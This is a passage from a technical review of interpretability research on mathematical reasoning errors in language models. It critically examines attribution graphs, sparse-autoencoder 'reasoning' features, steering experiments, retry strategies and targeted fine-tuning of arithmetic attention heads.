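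A graph can also be built from the text alone. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) links each written step of a solution to the steps it depends on. In its analysis of what drives a classifier's verdicts, a step's relative position accounted for 54.9% of the importance in correct solutions and 22.8% in wrong ones, where the connections between steps mattered more. Nobody has compared such a graph with CRV on the same steps. If the text graph detected errors as well as CRV does, the structure that CRV measures might already be visible in the writing.

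### Errors in MATH that the graphs left unexplained

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures on standard benchmarks and tried to explain each one. Their work gives a better indication of how often an attribution graph helps than two repaired expressions do. Their MATH failures come from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model than Llama 3.1 8B.

For each failure, they look for the first token at which the solution goes wrong and for a contrast token that would have put it back on track. Four language models propose the wrong token, and people check the proposals. The method then explains the difference between the two tokens' scores:

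Δ = score of the wrong token − score of the contrast token

The method works backwards through the original model with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that divides a score among the activations that produced it. It needs no transcoders and produces a heatmap of the input tokens that pushed the model towards or away from the wrong token. If the heatmap doesn't explain the failure, the next step is to examine an attribution graph whose nodes are whole hidden states.

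The heatmap explains some of the failures, only the graph explains others, and neither explains the rest. In the explained failures, the model gives too little weight to relevant tokens, too much weight to irrelevant ones, or both. In one instruction-following task, for example, the prompt forbids commas, but the word "commas" has too little influence to stop Qwen from writing a comma.

A substantial share of the MATH failures stayed unexplained even with the graph, though the exact share is hard to determine. Tan and colleagues collected 91 MATH failures and report that 37 of them (40.7%) had a clear pair of tokens to compare, but their appendices analyse only 16 or 17. In the first round of labelling, 5 of 16 MATH failures counted as explained, compared with 18 of 21 for instruction following and 12 of 19 for coding. The two annotators agreed on the category for only half of the MATH failures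 in that round, so what counts as an explanation is partly a matter of judgment.

These failures were also the easier ones to analyse. A failure qualified only if changing a single token would fix the solution and if Δ was above 1, which means that the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the contrast token. The most common reason for excluding a MATH failure was that it had no suitable contrast token, which can happen when a solution starts with the wrong approach or goes wrong gradually.

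The heatmaps did pass one test. Masking the most influential input tokens, an average of 1.7 per failure, changed the model's top choice in all 60 failures tested, which came from all the benchmarks. But Tan and colleagues count any change away from the wrong token as a fix, even if the model replaces one wrong digit with another.

They attribute the poor results on MATH to the coarseness of their graphs. A hidden state combines everything the model represents at one token and layer, while an arithmetic error may depend on a few neurons. In their example, Qwen has written that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4 and then adds 0 as the next digit. The correct digit is 1, since the true value is 1.4148. A graph of hidden states can show which tokens influenced that digit, but not how the model calculated the power.

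This explanation is plausible but untested, because Tan and colleagues leave graphs of individual neurons to future work. Finer graphs may not help if the model has no internal procedure for raising a number to the twentieth power. It might then guess a digit that often follows "1.4", and there would be no faulty step to find. Another of their MATH graphs is consistent with this, since the preference for the wrong token came mostly from the marker at the start of the text and very little from the reasoning that Qwen had written. Attention heads often attend to that marker when nothing elsewhere is relevant.

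## Whether "reasoning" and "error" features mean what their labels say

Feature 91814, which Zhao and colleagues set to zero to turn 105 into 147, has a fairly concrete label, since anyone can check whether a text contains a multiplication. Labels such as "reflection", "self-correction" and "reasoning error" are harder to check because they describe what the model is doing rather than what the text contains. Researchers usually find such features by comparing two kinds of text, which may differ in ways that have little to do with reasoning.

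### Picking features by contrast

The method needs one set of text that shows the behaviour and another that doesn't, for instance right and wrong solutions, or worked reasoning and ordinary prose. The researcher runs the model on both, records the SAE features, and ranks them by how much their activations differ. A common measure is Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation in one set − mean activation in the other) / s

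where s is the typical spread within the sets. If a feature averages 3 on reasoning text and 1 on other text, with a spread of 2, then d = 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

A large d shows that the feature separates the two sets, but not why. If the reasoning texts often contain the word "wait" and the others rarely do, a feature for that word will rank near the top. An SAE also has tens of thousands of features, so for almost any two sets, there will be some that separate them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs whose feature directions were random and stayed fixed throughout training. A classifier using only the best feature from such an SAE was still right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

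Theodorus, Swaytha and colleagues (2025) conducted an early search for error features, reported in *Finding Sparse Autoencoder Representations of Errors in CoT Prompting*. They used SAE activations to study logical inconsistencies, factual hallucinations and arithmetic mistakes in written steps, and present the work as an initial step.

*How does chain of thought think?* compares GSM8K runs with and without a chain of thought in Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Copying a few features from the chain-of-thought run into the run without one made the answer more probable in the larger model, but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. Copying features tests whether they influence the output, which ranking them does not.

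### ReasonScore

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason at length like the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Their SAE has 65,536 features and reads layer 19.

They started from words. They compared R1's reasoning traces with ordinary written solutions to the same problems, and from the words that R1 uses far more often they chose ten that seemed to mark reasoning. Words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" are typical. They then scored every feature on 10 million tokens of reasoning traces:

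ReasonScore = p × H^0.7 − q

Here p is the feature's share of all feature activation near the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three tokens after it, and q is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it is active near only one to 1 if it is equally active near all of them. If the feature responds equally to only two of the words, H is log 2 / log 10, or about 0.30, which cuts the first term to 43% of its size.

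Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand. They kept 46 that fired reliably on a recognisable concept, appeared in varied reasoning tasks, and promoted output tokens that made sense for reasoning. They sorted these into uncertainty, exploration and reflection.

A feature scores well by being active around certain words, so linking it to reasoning assumes that those words mark moments when the model is reasoning. The score's evenness term rules out a feature that is active only around "wait", but not one that is active around hesitant wording in general.

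They offer separate evidence for that assumption. They trained an SAE on the original Llama 3.1 8B with general web text, then trained it further on the reasoning model, on reasoning traces, or on both. They counted a feature as present if at least one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with that feature.

| SAE trained on | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|
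| Original model, web text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, web text | 0% |
| Original model, reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning traces | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

If these features simply detected words in the input, we would expect more of them in the third row, because the original model received the same words. So reasoning training seems to have changed something. The change could be in the reasoning itself, but a reasoning model also has to predict when to write "Wait", which the original model rarely had to do, and it would need new features for that too. Galichin and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature could be missing only because training rotated its direction.

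### What happened when they amplified the features

They then steered the model by adding each feature's direction to the hidden state, scaled to twice the feature's highest observed activation. They first tested all 46 features on MATH-500. Accuracy rose by at least half a point for 9 features, changed little or fell by up to 2 points for 29, and fell by up to 4 points for the other 8. They kept the best 9, plus feature 3942, which made the answers much shorter.

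The final tests used MATH-500, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores are for the majority answer among four attempts. These are the results for four of the features, with lengths in thousands of tokens:

| Feature amplified | AIME score | AIME length | MATH-500 score | MATH-500 length |
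|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12.4 | 93.2% | 3.9 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 12.0 | 95.0% | 3.6 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 14.7 | 95.4% | 4.1 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14.1 | 94.0% | 4.7 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 11.1 | 93.0% | 3.4 |

The abstract reports a 2.2-point gain together with reasoning traces that were 20.5% longer, but these two MATH-500 results came from different features. The gain came from feature 4395, and the longer traces came from feature 16778, which gained only 0.8 points. The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, came from feature 61104, which made the traces slightly shorter.

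That gain is also only four problems. Even if steering lost none of the problems the model had already solved, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight, and feature 61104 was the best of ten. The MATH-500 gains are probably slightly inflated too, because Galichin and colleagues had chosen nine of the ten features based on their scores on that same test.

Six features improved scores on all three benchmarks, which is harder to dismiss as luck. However, all of them were compared with the same single run without steering. If that run was unlucky on AIME, every feature would seem to help there. Even with feature 3942, chosen for its short answers, the model solved one more AIME problem than in that run. Several more runs without steering, and some with random features, would show how much of the improvement is real.

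### Features for a whole step

A single token may be too small a unit for a label like "wrong step". Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, therefore built an SAE that represents one step at a time:

1. An encoder, which starts as a copy of Qwen2.5 0.5B or Llama 3.2 1B, reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step.
2. Its last hidden state becomes a list of features, and a penalty keeps most of them at zero.
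3. A decoder receives the problem, the earlier steps and this list, and has to write the current step again.

The decoder already receives the earlier text, so the features only need to store what the new step adds. Yang and colleagues tested this by decoding steps in a different context, and language models used to judge the results detected almost no trace of the original context.

They then trained small classifiers to predict from the features whether a step was correct. The main comparison was an ordinary SAE, with its features combined over all the tokens in a step.

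| Features used | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the more common answer) | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary SAE, combined over the step | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% |

The step-level features do better than the ordinary SAE's features on GSM8K but slightly worse on MATH-500. They are far better at predicting a step's length and first token, but this is almost guaranteed because the decoder needs that information to reconstruct the step. The features therefore have to store wording along with any reasoning.

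The encoder in Yang and colleagues' experiment processes each step after it is written, so the experiment can't show that language models partly know whether a step is correct before they write it, as the paper concludes. Yang and colleagues also use the small Qwen encoder to score solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model, without using that model's activations. The features therefore describe text and could help to check it, but they aren't evidence about what happened inside the model that wrote it. Weighting 16 sampled answers by predicted correctness helped a little, raising the two small models' scores by 0.6 to 3.3 points over a plain majority vote.

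### Inserting three words into ordinary text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test contrast-based labels by looking for cases where they fail. They require a genuine reasoning feature to be more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay quiet when other text merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and to stay active when the reasoning is reworded.

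They ran 22 configurations, varying the model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking measure. The six models have 2 to 12 billion parameters and include DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, with the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained. In each configuration they took the top-ranked features, usually 100. They ranked features by Cohen's d in 20 configurations and by other measures of the same contrast in the other two. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most, inserted a few into ordinary web text, and measured how much the feature's activation rose. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and, for each feature, counted only the one with the largest effect. In the one configuration where they compare these methods, putting three tokens in front of the passage had the largest effect for about 70% of the features.

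Across the 14 main configurations, 1,036 of 1,400 features (74%) reacted to the inserted words, with rates between 45% and 90% in individual configurations. The effect was large (a d of 0.8 or more) for 614 of these features and small for 255. On the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, 77% reacted when the candidates came from mathematics problems and 59% when they came from general questions. Fewer features reacted in the two Gemma 2 models, at 43% to 56%.

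For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the paper also gives the raw activations. The mean across features rose from 417 to 550 after the insertion, close to the 558 measured on real reasoning. A few very active features dominate the mean, so the median better represents a typical feature. It rose from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the 144 measured on real reasoning.

This test shows that a few words are enough to activate many of these features, but not that the features represent only those words. "Wait" usually introduces a correction, so the word may lead a model to represent a correction even in a passage about something else. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be part of how a model reasons, and that a feature might respond to both wording and reasoning.

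### Counterexamples written by a language model

The features that did not react went on to a harder test, with up to 20 from each configuration. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, was given the texts that activated a feature most and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that contains no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of the original reasoning that should not. Text without reasoning counted if it reached half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

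None of the 248 features from the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 117 from three other models. One feature responded to words such as "separately" and "individually". It was active on reasoning that splits a multiplication into parts, but also on instructions for packing fragile china. Another responded to first-person plans of the form "First, I need to", whatever the plan was for.

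A result of zero out of 248 could mean that no single feature tracks reasoning, or that no feature of any kind can pass the test. Ma and colleagues don't report trying the test on features whose meaning is undisputed, such as one for a specific language or a named object. If Gemini could make those features fail just as easily, the test would provide little evidence about reasoning.

Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. Deciding to wrap the plates separately is a simple kind of planning, so a feature for dividing a task into parts ought to respond to it. The paraphrases sometimes remove deliberation as well as style. One keeps the facts of a problem about stickers but replaces the passage that works out which operation to use with a statement that the problem "requires basic arithmetic".

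Another limitation is that Ma and colleagues cut every text to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for a model to spot a mistake and go back. This may be why many of the features respond to openings such as "Let's break down" and "The problem asks". They also did not rank features by ReasonScore, so they did not test the 46 features. Those features probably would not do much better, because they were selected for their activity near ten specific words, but testing them would take little compute.

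A simpler result in the same paper may be more informative. A feature for reasoning in general should be among the top features for both the mathematics problems and the general questions. Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 features from each set at each Gemma 3 layer and found only 11 to 32 in common.

### Why sparsity might favour wording

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. They describe the hidden state during reasoning as the sum of two parts:

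h = a·v + b·g

The vector v is a fixed cue that accompanies most reasoning, such as the direction for "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning and is spread evenly over many directions.

An L1 penalty of strength λ reduces every feature by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. This is the same shrinkage that turned a feature of strength 4 into 3.5 in the earlier example. The fixed cue is a single large number, so it loses little. The variable part consists of many small numbers, and most of them vanish. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the formulas give:

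| Part of the hidden state | Number of directions | Share of its squared length that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cue | 1 | 64% |
| Variable part | 4 | 50% |
| Variable part | 100 | 1% |

The two parts start out equally large in every row. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for the TopK rule, which can keep only a few of the many small numbers.

The argument assumes that the variable part has no preferred directions. If language models have a stable direction for checking a result, for example, an SAE would keep it for the same reason that it keeps "wait". So the theory explains why an SAE would favour wording over reasoning if reasoning is spread out, but it can't establish that reasoning is spread out. Ma and colleagues call their theoretical model stylised and use it to motivate the experiments.

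### Finished solutions and correct solutions

Comparing right and wrong solutions avoids some of these problems because both sets contain reasoning, but wrong solutions often also look different from right ones. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took solutions from reinforcement learning, which gives each attempt a reward. They labelled 1,000 high-reward attempts "good" and 1,000 low-reward attempts "bad", and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 22 of Llama 3.1 8B.

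A subset of the features separated the two classes cleanly, with a silhouette score of 0.79, compared with 0.005 for all the features together. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. Nagilla and colleagues chose the subset for how well it separated the classes, so its high score is unsurprising. No feature in a public Llama Scope SAE that had not been trained on these solutions met their threshold.

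Nagilla and colleagues then tried to tell the classes apart without activations. A classifier based on words and phrases had an AUROC of 0.84, or 0.75 on held-out solutions. Using a solution's length, whether it closes its reasoning section, and whether it boxes a final answer gave an AUROC of 0.70. 99% of the good solutions had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. They conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the solution is complete.

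The broader claim that the difference is visible in the text has better support than the claim about completeness. With digits and answer formatting removed, the word-based classifier still scored 0.83, so it must have used other cues as well. The 0.70 figure is also uncertain, with a spread of 0.20 between test splits.

A feature that tracks whether a solution is complete would make a misleading error feature. It would correctly flag solutions that hit the length limit or trail off, but it would miss a dropped carry in a finished solution. Comparing only finished solutions, some right and some wrong, would remove much of this problem.

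### Formatting features in a reward model

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with ReasonScore, applied SAEs to a process reward model, a language model trained to score each step of a solution. In its experiments, each of seven models proposed five versions of every step, and the version that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored highest was kept. This selection raised the accuracy of standard mathematical models by up to a relative 75%. It did not help the three reasoning models, whose accuracy fell by as much as 14%.

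Dontsov and colleagues trained SAEs on the reward model and looked for features in layer 15 that were consistently more active on text from reasoning models. Of the 50 they found, ten responded to mathematical content, such as equations or words like "remainder" and "slope", and the other 40 to whitespace, punctuation, unusual characters and similar details. They conclude that the reward model judges reasoning models by their style.

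Their selection method weakens this conclusion. They picked features that distinguish one group of models' text from another's, and formatting is one of the most obvious differences between such texts. Finding formatting features this way shows that the reward model represents formatting, but not that formatting changes its scores. Setting the 40 features to zero and scoring the steps again would directly test whether it does.

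Linear probes on the reward model's second layer provide some independent evidence. They could predict much of the variation in the scores for reasoning models (R² above 0.6), but almost none of it for standard models. A score that can be predicted so early probably depends on something simple, though not necessarily on one of the 40 features. Reasoning models often write very short paragraphs, and each paragraph counted as a step, so length might be enough to predict the score.

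### Does successful steering rescue a feature?

One could reply to the wording tests that a feature seems to contribute to reasoning if amplifying it makes the model solve more problems, whatever activates it. Galichin and colleagues rely on this kind of evidence.

Steering shows that a direction influences the output, but not that its label is right, because wording also affects what the model writes next. A feature that only makes "wait" more likely could still raise accuracy, since a model that has just written "wait" often goes on to check its work, using abilities it already had.

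*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that amplified a feature in the same 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with randomly chosen features as controls. Accuracy on Countdown, a game about reaching a target number by arithmetic, rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. That gain is much larger than any in the ReasonScore study, yet the feature is labeled as a discourse marker for surprise in conversation. If amplifying a feature labeled as wording can double accuracy, a higher score doesn't show whether another feature represents wording or reasoning.

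Suppressing a feature can be more informative. *Finding an error detection feature in DeepSeek R1* describes a direction that makes the model more likely to write "Wait". The author considers the objection that the direction only controls this word, and replies that most natural corrections begin with "Wait" and that the model fails to correct its errors when the direction is suppressed. This is a reasonable reply, but banning the word might also stop the model from correcting its errors. The "error detection" label would be much more convincing if the model still corrected itself in other words when "Wait" was banned, and stopped only when the direction was also suppressed.

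Suppressing a feature can also simply damage the model. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, the researchers suppressed the three features with the largest total activation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one at a time, while the model was reasoning. They describe one, feature 4416, as a reasoning monitor. Suppressing it made the output five times as long and more repetitive, made mathematical typesetting much rarer, and left only 10% of the boxed answers. The other two features gave similar results, and the researchers conclude that reasoning and formatting share the same features.

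A feature with a very large total activation is active almost everywhere, so removing it changes the hidden state at nearly every token. Feature 4416 was about equally strong on easy problems (75.2) and olympiad problems (73.9), which fits a constant background signal at least as well as a monitor. Removing an equally large random component would show whether the damage from removing the feature has anything to do with reasoning.

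Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering test with the top three features for one layer of Gemma 3 12B. None of them raised accuracy. On AIME, the score stayed at 26.7% for one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% for the others. On GPQA Diamond, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The abstract calls these changes minimal, which understates a drop of 24 points. Steering this strong may have disrupted the model in general, so the test is only weak evidence against the features.

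### Could longer output explain the gains?

Amplifying "reasoning" and "error" features often makes the model write more, which gives it more chances to find a mistake. The gains in accuracy might therefore come from the extra length rather than from what the features represent.

In the ReasonScore results, trace length and accuracy don't correlate closely enough for length to fully explain the gains. Feature 61104 had the best AIME score with slightly shorter traces, while feature 16778 had the longest traces on MATH-500 but one of the smaller gains.

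Changing length by other means also has modest effects on accuracy. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), steering a model slightly towards or away from the end of its reasoning made the reasoning shorter or longer but changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, while strong steering caused repetitive loops. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering towards confidence shortened responses by 8% to 20% and slightly reduced accuracy. A change in length alone could produce a change of about one or two points on MATH-500.

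The effect of solution length depends on the problem, though. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length hardly matters for questions that a model nearly always or almost never gets right. For questions in between, accuracy is highest at or slightly below the usual length of a correct solution. A model that solves about half of the AIME problems may have many such questions, so making it write more could help or hurt.

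Galichin and colleagues scored answers by majority vote among four attempts, which may also favour longer traces. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that as outputs get longer, the accuracy of single answers rises and then falls, while the accuracy of the most common answer keeps rising. Longer reasoning makes individual answers vary more, and a majority vote offsets some of that variation, although four votes are too few to remove much of it.

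Comparing steered and unsteered traces of the same length would settle the question better than arguing from other studies. A researcher could lengthen the unsteered traces to match, for example by adding "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. Any advantage that steering still had would need an explanation other than length. Adding "Wait" as often as the steered model writes it would also control for wording.

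## Turning a diagnosis into a repair

Researchers have tried to correct mathematical errors by editing the question, changing the model's activations while it writes, deciding whether it should try again, and changing its weights. Each method needs different information from the diagnosis.

Rewriting the question is the repair that requires the least knowledge of the model's internals. It requires knowing which part the model misread and how that part should have been read. The main risk is that the rewriter also does some of the mathematics, as GPT-4 may have done when it rewrote questions for Wang and colleagues.

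### Steering with words and symbols

To steer a model, a researcher has to choose a layer, which tokens to act on, a direction and a strength. A poor choice may do nothing or ruin the text. A change close to the output may only replace the next word, which could be all that happened when Zhao and colleagues clamped a multiplication feature in Llama's last layer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, choose the direction from written solutions:

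1. GPT-4.1 writes two solutions to each of 100 problems. The verbal one describes the steps in words, and the symbolic one consists mostly of equations.
2. The model reads both, and an SAE gives each feature's average activation over the tokens of each version.
3. Features rank higher the more these two averages differ.
4. One of the top features is added to the hidden state while the model solves a problem.

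For feature t, with average activations v and s in the verbal and symbolic versions, the score and the change are

a = average of |v − s| over the 100 problems

h′ = h + λ·a·d

where d is the feature's decoder direction and λ sets the strength. The subtraction removes features that are about equally active in both versions, such as one for commas. For the SAE they used with the Llama models, this still left too many irrelevant features, so they averaged the differences first and then took the absolute value. A feature that is stronger by 2 in the verbal version of half the problems, and by 2 in the symbolic version of the other half, scores 2 by the first formula and 0 by the second.

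This contrast separates prose from notation rather than right solutions from wrong ones, because the method doesn't use examples of errors. One of the features that Li and colleagues recommend for steering is labeled "numeric expressions and mathematical components". Even if amplifying it helps, we still don't know what was going wrong.

Many models have no public SAE, so Li and colleagues also derived a version that works without one. They average the hidden states over each solution and subtract the symbolic average y from the verbal average x. They then look for the direction u, of length 1, that makes

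the sum of (u·(x − y))² over the 100 problems

as large as possible. The answer is the leading eigenvector of AAᵀ, where the columns of A are the 100 differences. If the SAE's feature directions were exactly perpendicular, projecting x − y onto one of them would give that feature's difference in activation, so u plays the part of a top-ranked feature. They tried the first ten eigenvectors. However, u and −u solve the problem equally well, so the calculation can't tell whether to push the model towards words or towards symbols.

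These are the accuracies, in percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B:

| Problems | No steering | With an SAE feature | Without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (300 problems) | 82.67 | 85.67 | 85.67 |
| MATH-500, levels 3 and 4 | 78.11 | 79.83 | 82.83 |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 72.96 | 76.30 | 78.15 |
| MathOAI | 78.60 | 83.40 | 83.00 |

SAE steering helped the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B less, adding at most 2.7 points on any dataset and nothing on MATH-500. The version without an SAE raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores by 1 to 4 points.

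The gains are probably inflated. Li and colleagues took the 100 problems from MathOAI, which is also one of the test sets, and searched for good features and strengths on the 300 GSM8K test problems. The standard error of a score near 83% on 300 problems is about 2 points, so choosing the best of several settings could produce much of a 3-point gain by luck. They also didn't try the obvious control, a random direction of the same length.

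The test conditions may also have lowered the models' scores, and steering may partly have compensated for them. MATH-500 solutions were limited to 2,500 tokens, but the same DeepSeek model averaged 3,900 tokens on MATH-500 in Galichin and colleagues' tests. A repetition penalty made the models less likely to reuse tokens already in the text, although mathematical solutions have to repeat numbers. Without steering, Llama scored 24.8% on the four-option MMLU questions, no better than guessing.

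### Knowing about a hazard without reporting it

A direction can track the right answer closely and still be useless for correcting the model. In a medical study, *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45%) in its replies, but a linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

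Basu and colleagues found 3,695 SAE features associated with hazards. They clamped the top 20 at their average level in cases where the model had caught the hazard, then at twice that level. Neither change made the model catch any of the 79 hazards it had missed or miss any of the 65 it had caught. Clamping random features had no effect either.

Their best method added the difference between the average hidden states for detected and missed hazards. At high strength it corrected 19 of the 79 misses (24%) and lost 4 of the 65 detections. At a tenth of that strength it corrected 5 and lost 5, about the same as a random direction, which corrected 7 and lost 7. They calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on, so even 24% may be optimistic.

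They suggest that later layers compensated for the change to the SAE features. But they trained the SAE on only the 400 cases, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token, compared with 50 in Llama Scope. It may therefore not have isolated anything useful. An effect of exactly zero, even for random features at the same layer, could also be caused by a bug in the code. Raising the clamp value until the text changed would have ruled that out.

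The gap between what the probe can detect inside the model and what the model's replies flag is also smaller than it looks. The paper subtracts 45% from 98.2% to get a gap of 53 points, but 45% is the share of hazards flagged and 98.2% is an AUROC, so the difference has no clear meaning. A better program for reading the replies raises the 45% to 73%. The probe may also have had an easier task than recognising hazards, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A classifier given only the source of each case would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

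Still, given this result, we shouldn't assume that a feature that correlates with an error can correct it. In mathematics, Yuchi and colleagues found a similar gap when models compared numbers in mixed notation, and fine-tuning closed that gap.

### Which failures more sampling can rescue

A warning that the answer may be wrong is enough to trigger a retry. Retrying may help if the model usually solves the problem, since the first failure may have come from random sampling. If the model consistently generates the same wrong step, a retry will probably repeat it.

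Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, measured how common these cases are. They gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters problems from GSM8K, a code-prediction test and a graduate science test, and studied 1,423 cases in which a model had failed a problem at least once in ten attempts. They compared a plain retry with raising the sampling temperature at one point, and with mixing in the scores from a checkpoint of the same model before its final training:

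mixed score = 0.7 × the model's score + 0.3 × the earlier checkpoint's score

A retry can pick a less likely token by chance, but it doesn't change which token the model scores highest. Mixing in an earlier checkpoint's scores can change that. For example, suppose the model scores a wrong token at 3 and the right one at 2, while the earlier checkpoint scores them at 0 and 4. With weights of 0.7 on the model and 0.3 on the checkpoint, the mixed scores are 2.1 and 2.6, so the right token now scores higher.

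Plain retries were enough in 43% of the cases, and nothing worked in 20%. In the other 37%, a retry failed at least half the time and one of the other interventions did at least 5 percentage points better.

Islah and colleagues then wrote a rule that selects an intervention using three measures of the token probabilities in the failed attempts. In the 37% of cases where some intervention beats a retry, the rule raised the success rate from 16.3% to 28.5%, though part of this gain comes from how those cases were defined. In the remaining cases it lowered the success rate by 7.2 points, and overall it did no better than retrying. Because the rule never selects a plain retry, a second rule would be needed to identify when a retry is enough.

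The study also tested whether it matters where the intervention acts. The intervention mixed the scores at a token where a detector found unusually strong disagreement between the model and its earlier checkpoint, and the control mixed them at a random position. Among the hard cases, the random position did better by 6.9 points for the Qwen3 models and the detected one did better by 11.4 points for a distilled DeepSeek model, so locating the disagreement didn't reliably help.

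### Telling the model what went wrong

A retry can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out when retrying is worthwhile. Suppose a detector flags N answers and a fraction π of them are wrong. If a retry corrects a wrong answer with probability R and spoils a right one with probability D, the number of right answers changes by

N × (πR − (1 − π)D)

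This is positive only if π is greater than D / (R + D).

Hegde tested this with Llama 2 7B Chat, which solves only 27.8% of the GSM8K test problems. The detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were right. Retrying corrected 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) and turned 50 of the right ones wrong (74.6%), for a net gain of 8 problems out of 1,319. At these rates, retrying raises the score only if at least 85.9% of the flagged answers are wrong, and 87.6% were. Even a perfect detector that flagged 540 wrong answers would gain only about 66 problems, or 5 percentage points, at the same correction rate.

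When Sun and colleagues used probes to guide re-prompting, the retries spoiled none of 22 correct steps, but that result is compatible with a true D of up to about 13%, slightly above their R. Under the formula, the detector's break-even precision could therefore be anywhere from zero to about one half.

Hegde's retries include a diagnosis based on the written solution, not on activations. A program checks each equation and classifies the failure, and the model then gets worked examples chosen for that type of failure. This recovered 18.5% of 1,068 failures from the training set, compared with 15.1% for a retry without the diagnosis. The difference, about 36 problems, is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.010). The diagnosis was almost always right on the training problems, but it was right 59% of the time on the test problems, where a classifier had to guess the type of failure.

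Hegde argues that knowing the type of failure helps so little because most failed solutions have no correct part to keep. Only 32.9% of them contain a false equation, and in about half of those it is the first step, so only about 16% of failures have correct work before the first false equation. In the other two thirds of failures, every equation is true but the plan is wrong. For example, one problem asks how much Janet earns each day by selling the eggs left from her ducks' 16 after she eats three and bakes with four. The model starts with 16 × 3 = 48, which is true but irrelevant to the question.

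The 16% is probably too low. A solution can calculate the price of a basket correctly and then add a discount instead of subtracting it. The first half of that solution is worth keeping, even though none of its equations is false. The fatal steps that Subhnil and colleagues found in Qwen3's solutions also suggest that there is more to repair in stronger models' solutions than in Llama 2's, although the repair would have to find wrong decisions, not just arithmetic errors.

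### Retraining the parts that do arithmetic

Changing the weights affects every later answer, so the diagnosis has to identify components that matter for many problems, and the repair has to leave the model's other abilities intact.

In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) used a form of activation patching to find the attention heads that matter for arithmetic in Llama 2 7B. They ran the model on a sentence such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" and on a version with "nothing" in place of "plus". They then copied one head's output at a time from the second run into the first and measured how far the right answer's score fell. Fewer than 5% of the heads had a noticeable effect, and these attended mostly to the numbers and the operator. Disabling these heads cut accuracy by about 70%, while disabling random heads changed it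 by at most 2%.

They then fine-tuned only the top 32 of the model's 1,024 heads on four sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K accuracy rose from 14.6% to 27.4%, compared with 24.6% after fine-tuning the whole model. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, from 46.0% to 46.4%, whereas fine-tuning the whole model lowered it to 40.5%.

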